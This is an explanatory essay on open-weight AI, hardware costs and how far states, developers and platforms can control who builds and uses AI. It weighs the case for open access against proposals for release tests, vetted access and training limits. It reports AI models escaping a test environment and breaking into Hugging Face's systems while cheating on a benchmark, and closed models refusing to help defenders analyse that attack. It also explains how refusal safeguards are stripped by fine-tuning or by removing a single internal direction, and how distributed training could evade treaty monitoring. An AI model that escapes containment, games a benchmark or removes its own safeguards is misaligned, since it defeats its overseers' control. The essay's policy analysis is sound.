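# Open-source AI tools and cheap accelerators: how far outsiders can control who builds and uses AI

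## What it takes to build or run an AI system, and where outsiders can intervene

Open-source artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that people other than its makers can download, run and change. The term loosely covers finished models, the programs that train and run them, and the software that drives robots. Most of this is free. Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, cost money, but anyone can buy a small one in a shop or rent a large one by the hour.

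Governments, AI companies and international bodies want some say over who builds AI and how people use it. External control here means the power of anyone other than the user, such as a state, developer or platform, to decide whether and how someone builds or uses an AI system. People disagree about how much of that power is left and whether it is worth using. Some defend open access, some want to keep the most dangerous models unreleased, and some expect the technology to spread anyway and would rather prepare for it.

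Building a model takes chips, software, data and skilled people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists talent, data, compute and infrastructure. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without the original data, chips or team. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished model only requires downloading its weights.

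Where outsiders can intervene depends largely on who has the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a service, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

### Three budgets

What someone can do with a model depends on their hardware, and memory matters at least as much as speed because the weights have to fit in it. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 20 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 40 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation, or storing each weight with fewer bits, reduces this to 10 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

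The smallest budget covers one gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top consumer model, has 32 GB of memory, so that 20-billion-weight model fits only after quantisation. The card launched at $1,999 and had reached $4,288 by August 2026, according to Bendle's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). By 15 November the lowest price at the American retailer Newegg was $6,599, still only about the price of a used car, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general rose 35 per cent in three months. At the end of November, Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090* reported that the RTX 5090's price was falling again.

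The next option is a single server with eight data-centre accelerators, which a university department, a start-up or a well-funded criminal group could afford. IntuitionLabs, drawing on other firms' 2026 price guides, estimates that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips costs $250,000 to $320,000 and one with eight of the newer H200 chips costs $320,000 to $420,000. Retail listings at SabrePC start at about $253,000 for either type, well below the H200 estimate. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. A server with eight of the later B200 chips has 1.44 terabytes, according to the server maker Supermicro. That is just enough to hold the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 4 bits each (1.4 terabytes), but it leaves almost no memory for running the model.

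Few people need to buy such a machine. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the lower rate, eight chips cost about $22 an hour, or a little over $1,000 for a weekend. The rent would match the lowest purchase price after about sixteen months of continuous use.

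The third budget, for a large AI company's cluster, is far larger than the first two. Such a cluster is built from racks like Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 accelerators and costs up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 1,400 of these racks, which at that price would cost roughly $12 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

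### Four activities with very different costs

The phrase "building AI" covers at least four things, and their costs differ by many orders of magnitude.

Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them over a very large body of text or other data until the model predicts it well. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, for instance to teach it a legal drafting style or to stop it from refusing requests. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be a closed model because its weights aren't needed. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions.

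A rule of thumb shows how far apart these are. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The table applies these figures to invented but plausible cases, at the October transaction price.

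| Activity | Example | Total FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 100 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 60 years | about $11 million |
| Distillation | 10 billion weights, 1 billion tokens of a stronger model's output | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | about 5 hours | about $115, plus the cost of the output |
| Fine-tuning | 100 billion weights, 10 million tokens | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about half an hour | about $11 |
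| Inference | 100 billion weights, one answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | under a tenth of a second | a fraction of a cent |

These numbers are idealised. They leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, which are a large part of why leading models cost hundreds of millions rather than eleven million. They also leave out memory. Training every weight of a 100-billion-weight model takes several times the memory needed to store the weights, which is more than eight H100s have. Small groups get round this in fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them. Nobody has a comparable way to train a leading model from scratch on a single server. Still, the millionfold gap between the training and fine-tuning rows explains why a published model is so useful to people with little hardware, since someone else has already paid to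 train it.

Inference can cost less than the table suggests, because many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. One such model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. NVIDIA puts the cost of running it on Blackwell systems at $0.02 per million tokens, but NVIDIA is advertising its own chips under favourable conditions, and a hobbyist with one card will not match that cost.

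### What the free software saves

A small group with the right chips can now download all the software it needs, most of which it would have had to write itself twenty years ago. Each layer of that software takes care of a different part of the work.

PyTorch, which began at Facebook, handles training. A researcher describes a model in a few pages of code, and PyTorch works out how each weight should change after every batch of data. It runs the arithmetic on one accelerator or splits it across many. Without it, a group would need specialists who could write software to calculate derivatives and program the chips before it could train anything.

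Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts a public library of models and datasets, so developers can find them in one place. Its free code also spares them most of the setup, since a few lines are enough to download a model and load it into PyTorch, ready for use or fine-tuning.

The programs llama.cpp and vLLM both handle inference, but for different users. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in 2023 to run language models on ordinary computers. It works with quantised weights and can split the work between a graphics card and the computer's main processor, so someone whose card is too small for a model can still run it, though slowly. This saves them from buying a data-centre chip. vLLM, from the University of California, Berkeley, serves many people at once. It divides the memory each conversation needs into small blocks, so little is wasted, and runs many requests together. One server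 can therefore do work that would otherwise take several.

The licences of PyTorch, llama.cpp and vLLM let anyone copy and alter the code. On Nvidia hardware, however, these tools run on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming layer, which is free of charge but not open source. The stack therefore depends more on one American supplier than it appears to.

A robot operating system is software that passes messages between the parts of a robot, such as its cameras, its motors and the program that plans its movements. The best known is ROS, which is free. A robot operating system usually runs on top of an ordinary operating system like Linux and comes with ready-made components, so builders do not have to write every part themselves.

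### Open weights and open source

Companies often describe a model as "open source" when they have published only the weights. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, run, change and share. The equivalent for a model would be to publish the weights, training data and training code under a licence that permits the same uses.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model in the narrow sense. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is fully open source because the institute publishes its data and training code as well as the weights. Some models fall in between. Bengio and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, which has public weights, data and code but a licence that restricts its use.

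Publishing a model's training data and code along with its weights matters less for external control than for science or trust. Someone who wants to run a model, strip out its refusals or build it into a drone needs little besides the weights. Data and code matter mainly to someone who wants to repeat the training, and that person also needs the chips. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), thinks the difference matters a great deal, and he is right if the aim is science or trust. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he calls publishing weights alone "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot see what went into the model or why it behaves as it does.

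### Where an outsider can step in

There are five main places to intervene. A government can restrict the sale of chips. It can also require companies that rent out chips to check their customers. Both are forms of compute governance, which means steering AI through the supply, location and use of chips. A developer can decide not to release a model's weights, or a state can try to require it to withhold them. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can refuse or remove a model. Finally, governments can prosecute users for fraud, attacks on computer networks or anything else that is already a crime, whatever tool they used.

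Closed models add one more point of intervention, the developer's own service. Casper and colleagues write that developers can use it to check who their customers are, filter requests and answers, monitor for misuse, and withdraw a model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. Governments can also force a withdrawal. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

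No such order could work on a model that people have already downloaded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that set open weights apart, and each one weakens some form of control.

- **Broader access.** A developer may limit who can have the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating in public. Lack of skill or computing power can still keep people out.
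- **Greater customisability.** Users can quantise a model, fine-tune it or cut parts away, and they can also train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. (Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar weakness when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.)
- **Local adaptation and inference.** A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records in the building. Anybody else can keep their activities in the building too.
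- **No way to rescind access.** The developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall copies. By the count of Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.
- **No way to monitor or moderate use.** By default the developer never sees what people ask the model or what it answers.

Once a model's weights are published, the release decision no longer offers any control. Before then, it is probably the strongest of the five points of intervention, because a single refusal to publish prevents every download as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

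Hosting platforms keep some influence because they can remove a model, which makes it harder to find. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. A determined wrongdoer can look for a copy elsewhere or get one from a friend.

How much control outsiders have over a model's use depends on where it runs, and Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three cases. A company that hosts particular models for its customers knows which ones they are using and can work with the developer to watch for abuse. A general cloud provider rents out a machine and may know only who pays for it. On a personal computer, there is no intermediary. Cloud checks therefore mainly affect people who need a lot of hardware, including anyone who wants to run a model the size of Kimi K3 without buying a server, and have little effect on someone whose model fits on a gaming card.

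Restrictions on chip sales can slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the current one a group can run at once, but they don't affect chips that people already own.

The law still applies to users' conduct after a model is released, but evidence may be harder to obtain. The developer of a closed model may hold a record of the requests and can close the account, whereas with a downloaded model the police may have only the harm itself to work from. Casper and colleagues add that different people, sometimes in different countries, have often modified an open-weight model several times before it reaches the person who misuses it, and it can be hard to establish which of them introduced the harmful behaviour.

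## The case for open access

Many supporters of open access see it as an advantage that nobody can recall published weights. They argue that open models spread the benefits of AI, push prices down, let users keep their data to themselves and run the models as they like, and let outside researchers check whether the models are safe. They also think that many defenders with good tools protect society better than a few gatekeepers do, and that closed control leaves too much power with a few companies or governments.

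Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, set out most of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), while arguing against a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a more commercial version in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the release of the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024.

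### The industry letter of July 2026

The version of the case for open access with the most signatures is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026), and 25 companies and organisations signed on the first day, 24 July, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering curbs on Chinese models.

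The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They also defend distillation, though not unlawful copying from closed models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but don't think these justify a ban.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon. OpenAI's signature was a mild surprise, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described OpenAI and Anthropic that same week as allies in warning policymakers about powerful open models. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release anything.

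Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejected the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

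### What the signatories stand to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and every extra model someone runs adds to demand for them. Downloadable models also tend to run on the servers of ordinary businesses and regional cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explained that these buyers have no chips of their own design to use instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to the Chinese-language report *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Microsoft rents out machines whichever model its customers choose, and the venture funds that signed the open-weights letter back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. Anthropic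 has an interest too, since it sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Nvidia would probably favour open models whether or not they were good for the public, so its signature is weak evidence either way. 钟 (2026), in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈*, reported that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA. That is a fair complaint about Nvidia's consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether publishing weights does good.

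Meta has changed its position more than once. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched a new closed model, Muse Spark (Quartz, 2026), which was still closed when Meta signed the letter.

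Meta then reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model for laptops, under a permissive licence. Meta published Zuckerberg's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", Meta's main source of income. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model, under a licence with some commercial limits (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

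### Prices and competition

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and customers who dislike one host's price can switch to another without changing models. The signatories add that a business can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when needed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in early 2026 that open models produced one in four of all tokens. Nvidia sells the chips, and Tom's Hardware gives no method for the figure, so it is best treated as a rough sign that many people use open models.

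This is a factual premise and probably the safest of the five. It would be false if customers paid about as much for open models as for closed ones for work of the same quality, or if two or three cloud companies did nearly all the hosting. Closed developers also compete with one another, so the benefit to measure is the further fall in prices that open models bring.

### Data and control

In 2024 Zuckerberg said he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor again, as it had when building apps for Apple's phones, where Apple set the rules and could block features. He expected other companies to feel the same about AI. Many companies also have data they can't send to an outside service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses that need open models.

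Customers can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. The American export order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A business running a downloaded model would have kept working.

Privacy is a weaker reason for open access than independence. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promises personal agents that keep the user's information hidden from everyone else, and he compares this to encryption on WhatsApp. If a company can offer that privacy through its own service, and outsiders can verify it, users don't need the weights to keep their data private, though they would still need them to avoid depending on the company.

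### Safety research

A researcher who studies a closed model usually sends it text and reads the answer. If the answer changes from one month to the next, the cause could be new weights, new hidden instructions or a new filter, and an outsider can't easily tell which. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal activity, retrain it to see how well its safeguards hold, and repeat an experiment years later on the same weights.

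In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found in each a single pattern that largely governed refusal. Removing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. An outsider couldn't have run this experiment on a closed model. The result showed researchers how shallow these safeguards were, but it also gave everyone else a cheap way to remove them.

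Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Howard and the signatories both cite the history of open-source software, where many people read the code, find faults and publish repairs. The comparison holds better for finding faults than for repairing them. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code. Users install software repairs to be secure, whereas someone who wants a model to help with a crime has no reason to switch to a safer version. Amodei's doubt about safeguards therefore seems right for models already in circulation. Researchers can still use what they learn from those models to improve the next generation, including closed models.

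The argument from research would be weaker if outsiders could do equally good work on closed models that the developer let them inspect and retrain under supervision. It would also be weaker if results from open models didn't apply to the strongest closed ones.

### Many defenders

Howard argues that most people are not criminals, so if everyone has capable AI, most of it will be in the hands of people who want to create and protect. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

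An incident in July 2026 gave the signatories a real example. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the logs of the attack, but they refused on security grounds. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. Companies that control access to models can evidently shut out a victim during an emergency. But a closed developer could fix this problem by verifying which users are defenders. The attack also came from OpenAI's own models, so the case is weak evidence of how much open weights help attackers.

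Zuckerberg's argument also depends less on equal access than it first appears to. He writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than bad actors, and that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. He wants developers to give the government early versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems. Defenders get a head start only if developers withhold the newest model from everyone else for a time, so his argument supports wide release after a delay better than immediate release.

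Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that a capable model could help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. Whether defenders gain more than attackers is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between computer security and biology. If successful attacks rose after capable releases and repairs did not keep pace, that would be strong evidence against the premise that defenders gain more.

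### Concentrated power

Howard's strongest warning is about the danger of control itself. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than they can a computer or a pen. A regulator who wants to prevent all misuse must therefore keep the public away from the model and allow only a restricted service. The developer's staff still have the full version, and they can use it to build better models faster than anyone outside. As the gap widens, people who want power try to steal the weights or get jobs at the company or the licensing body. He fears that whoever wins control of the models could become more powerful than any state.

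People outside the industry share the worry. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which users can't inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. The London think tank Chatham House calls concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce. That claim is too strong, because competition law and public audits can also restrain a company.

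Weights are also just one source of power. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but the owner of 100,000 accelerators can run thousands of copies for every one that runs on a single server. Publishing weights narrows the gap in what people can do with AI, but a very large gap in scale remains. This premise would be doubtful if the companies with the most chips still took nearly all the gains with open models widely available.

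### Is access good, or is control futile?

Supporters often conflate the claim that open access does more good than harm with the claim that nobody can prevent it.

Howard makes two arguments against trying to control AI. He calls the attempt "pointless and ineffective", because people can copy weights easily and could pool their gaming computers to train models. He also warns that control would work well enough to divide society into those with full models and those without. The two claims are consistent only if leaks give the full models to governments, big companies and criminals but not to the law-abiding public. That could happen, but there is little sign of it so far. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, for instance, the public got it too.

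People can support open access to AI without believing that control is futile. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) grants that open-weight models pose special safety problems. He still wants the American government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, which assumes that governments can shape what developers release. Someone who thought open release was harmful on balance but unstoppable would instead spend the money on vaccines and network repairs.

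Supporters who argue from the benefits of open access should accept withholding a particular model if its harms are clearly greater. Those who argue that controls are futile have to show that controls fail, and they would be wrong if a restriction worked.

### Other people's freedom

Part of the case for open access is the belief that people should be able to use powerful tools without asking permission, which is a value that no evidence could refute. Howard compares open AI to the spread of education and the vote. But open access also puts at stake the freedom of people who don't use the tools. If a criminal steals someone's savings with a model's help, or a stranger turns someone's photograph into pornography, the victim never agreed to take that risk.

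Zuckerberg would answer that these people can have capable AI too, as in his example of a court where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. But opposing lawyers argue under the same rules before a judge, while a person shown in a fake photograph isn't helped by owning an image generator.

Howard would regulate how people use AI and leave development alone. He would punish people who do harm, require safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers that could be used to make a dangerous virus. Regulating use works reasonably well for ordinary crimes when the police can find the offender, but that is harder when the model ran on a private computer. He can also argue that closed control threatens bystanders too, because whoever runs the model that most people get their information from could censor that information or shape what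 people believe.

So both sides of the argument involve freedom, and which side weighs more depends on what a given model can do. Supporters of open access have much the stronger case when a model mostly writes code and summarises documents. Their case is far weaker when a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. Amodei has the stronger position on pandemics, because a government can't wait for one to happen before responding, as it can with fraud.

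## The case for restricting the release of dangerous models

Most people who want to restrict open release worry about models that could help someone make a pandemic virus or shut down a power grid. They think developers should not publish the weights of such models, but they don't object to most open-weight models.

Supporters of restrictions disagree about what form they should take. Some would allow developers to publish only models that pass safety tests. Others would limit certain capabilities to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, thinks restrictions must start earlier, with an international treaty that limits training itself.

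### The shared argument

The basic argument has six premises:

1. Some present or future model can give a person of ordinary skill real help in causing a catastrophe.
2. Anyone who downloads that model can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved.
3. Nobody can take the weights back if harm follows.
4. Defenders can't prepare for the harm or repair it quickly enough.
5. Attackers couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere.
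6. Society can have most of the model's benefits without the weights being public.

If all six are true, the developer should keep the weights private even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, because it can still publish them later but can never withdraw them once they are public.

Hardly anyone disputes that users can remove today's safeguards or that published weights cannot be recalled. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

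It is harder to say whether any model is dangerous enough for the argument to apply. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought existing models probably did not pose the most extreme risks, and their argument was about models they expected soon.

Seger and colleagues use criteria from Shevlane and Dafoe to assess whether defenders can keep up. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders, because a repair is easy to write, fixes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. A flaw in an AI model is hard to locate, and any repair tends to be partial. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. They also expect the balance to vary from model to model, and I would give that most weight.

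The weakest premise in the case for restriction is that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere. If a rival publishes an equally capable model a month later, withholding the first one delays attackers by a month. Advocates of testing therefore need other countries to test as well. Limiting access to vetted users gives defenders little more than a head start. MIRI proposes to solve the problem by stopping the training of such models everywhere.

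MIRI also disagrees with the others about whether a developer can safely keep a copy of a dangerous model. Those who favor testing or vetted access assume that such a model is reasonably safe on a company's own servers, but MIRI doesn't think a sufficiently capable model is safe anywhere.

### Tests before release

Seger and colleagues made an early and careful case for testing. They recommend that developers and governments recognise that some models will be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". They say a developer should examine both the model as built and what it could do after someone fine-tunes it for harm, and should consider other ways to share it, such as releasing it in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. Where the stakes are high enough, they think governments should enforce this through liability, licences or fines.

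*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of access. Most models would stay open. If a model crosses a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them access to the model's weights. As models improve, some may not be safe to release under any open tier.

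Each developer now decides alone whether to release a model. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, as they admit, because general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons. Their later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, gives a better example. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned one to do malicious tasks and concluded that they would not be substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting any comparable test.

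Limiting downloads to verified users looks unreliable. Özcan and colleagues compare it to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. But Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model in the same way, and the model leaked. A sandbox avoids that risk, though researchers lose some of the freedom that makes open weights useful to them.

Amodei's post of 27 July 2026, published by Anthropic, is the best-known recent version of the case for testing. He rejects a ban on open-weight models, including a ban on American companies using Chinese ones, because the people he fears "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asks for three other measures:

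- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment is whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended.) Less capable models would be exempt.

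Only the last of these is about release. The measures on chips and distillation address what he calls his primary concern, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He writes that this danger does not depend on whether such a government's models have open weights, and that the worst one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army.

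Amodei wants the tests to show whether open models add risk and whether new training methods can reduce it. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would hurt China too. That is possible, but without China's agreement, an American law would leave the developers of the strongest open models free to publish whatever they liked.

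### Access for vetted users

The purpose of testing is to determine whether a model is safe to publish. Vetted access is for capabilities assumed to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and is an attempt to limit them to people who can be trusted. The developer usually keeps the weights, so it can monitor what people do with the model and revoke their access.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for computer security. OpenAI began with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Users who pass the strictest checks get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was more restrictive, initially giving Mythos Preview, a model very good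 at finding and exploiting security flaws, to only about 40 organisations.

By June Anthropic had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The general public got Fable 5, a version that passes some risky questions about security and biology to a weaker model. The arrangement keeps dangerous tools away from most criminals, but it also lets two companies charge for the best tools and decide which security firms get them. Defenders the system doesn't recognise can also be denied help, as Hugging Face was when closed models refused its requests during the July attack.

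In biology, the proposal comes from outside the large AI companies. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts models trained on biological data into four levels of risk. Developers would publish only the lowest level in full. For the rest, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at each higher level. The checks could be lighter for people who used the tool through the developer's service, because the developer could still monitor them. A tool that helps with vaccines by predicting how a new virus will spread could also help someone design a worse virus, so a single rule for everyone would either block the vaccine work or give attackers access to the tool.

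Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

Vetted access makes most sense for specialised tools with a small, identifiable group of users. It works poorly for a general model that millions of people use for ordinary work, unless the developer can separate the dangerous part from the rest, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. It also doesn't stop another developer from publishing the same capability.

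### Limits on training

MIRI mainly fears superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. It expects that building such an AI with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, whoever built it. Keeping the weights private would not help if the model were out of control.

Treaty proposals are not new. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft is more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

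| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those bans | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and the coalition monitors it |
| Owning connected chips | More than 16 H100s' worth of computing, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

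The proposed limits are far below what companies do now. OpenAI used about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, five times the proposed maximum. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and none of them caused a catastrophe. A limit this low therefore needs a justification.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and that a developer can measure what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. Training methods also improve, so the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year by one estimate, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster. It expects the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time a training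 run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a better model than it does today.

MIRI applies the same reasoning to small clusters. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the threshold for a ban. A larger unregistered cluster could break the ban sooner. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, three years from now a single H100 will be able to do what takes 16 today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips as well. Otherwise, they write, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

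Someone could also scatter thousands of accelerators among small sites and train one model over the internet. MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026 to make this harder. It estimates in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the limit nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. But it concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

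A gaming card and a server with eight H100s both fall well below these limits, but a server with eight B200s exceeds the memory limit. The treaty lets people keep using old models, but anyone who wanted to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits entirely on accelerators would need registered hardware.

The treaty would do much less about the misuse of models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, so their treaty would limit only large modifications. Fine-tuning a large model can take less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger monitoring, so a criminal could strip the safeguards from an old model and stay far below the treaty's limits.

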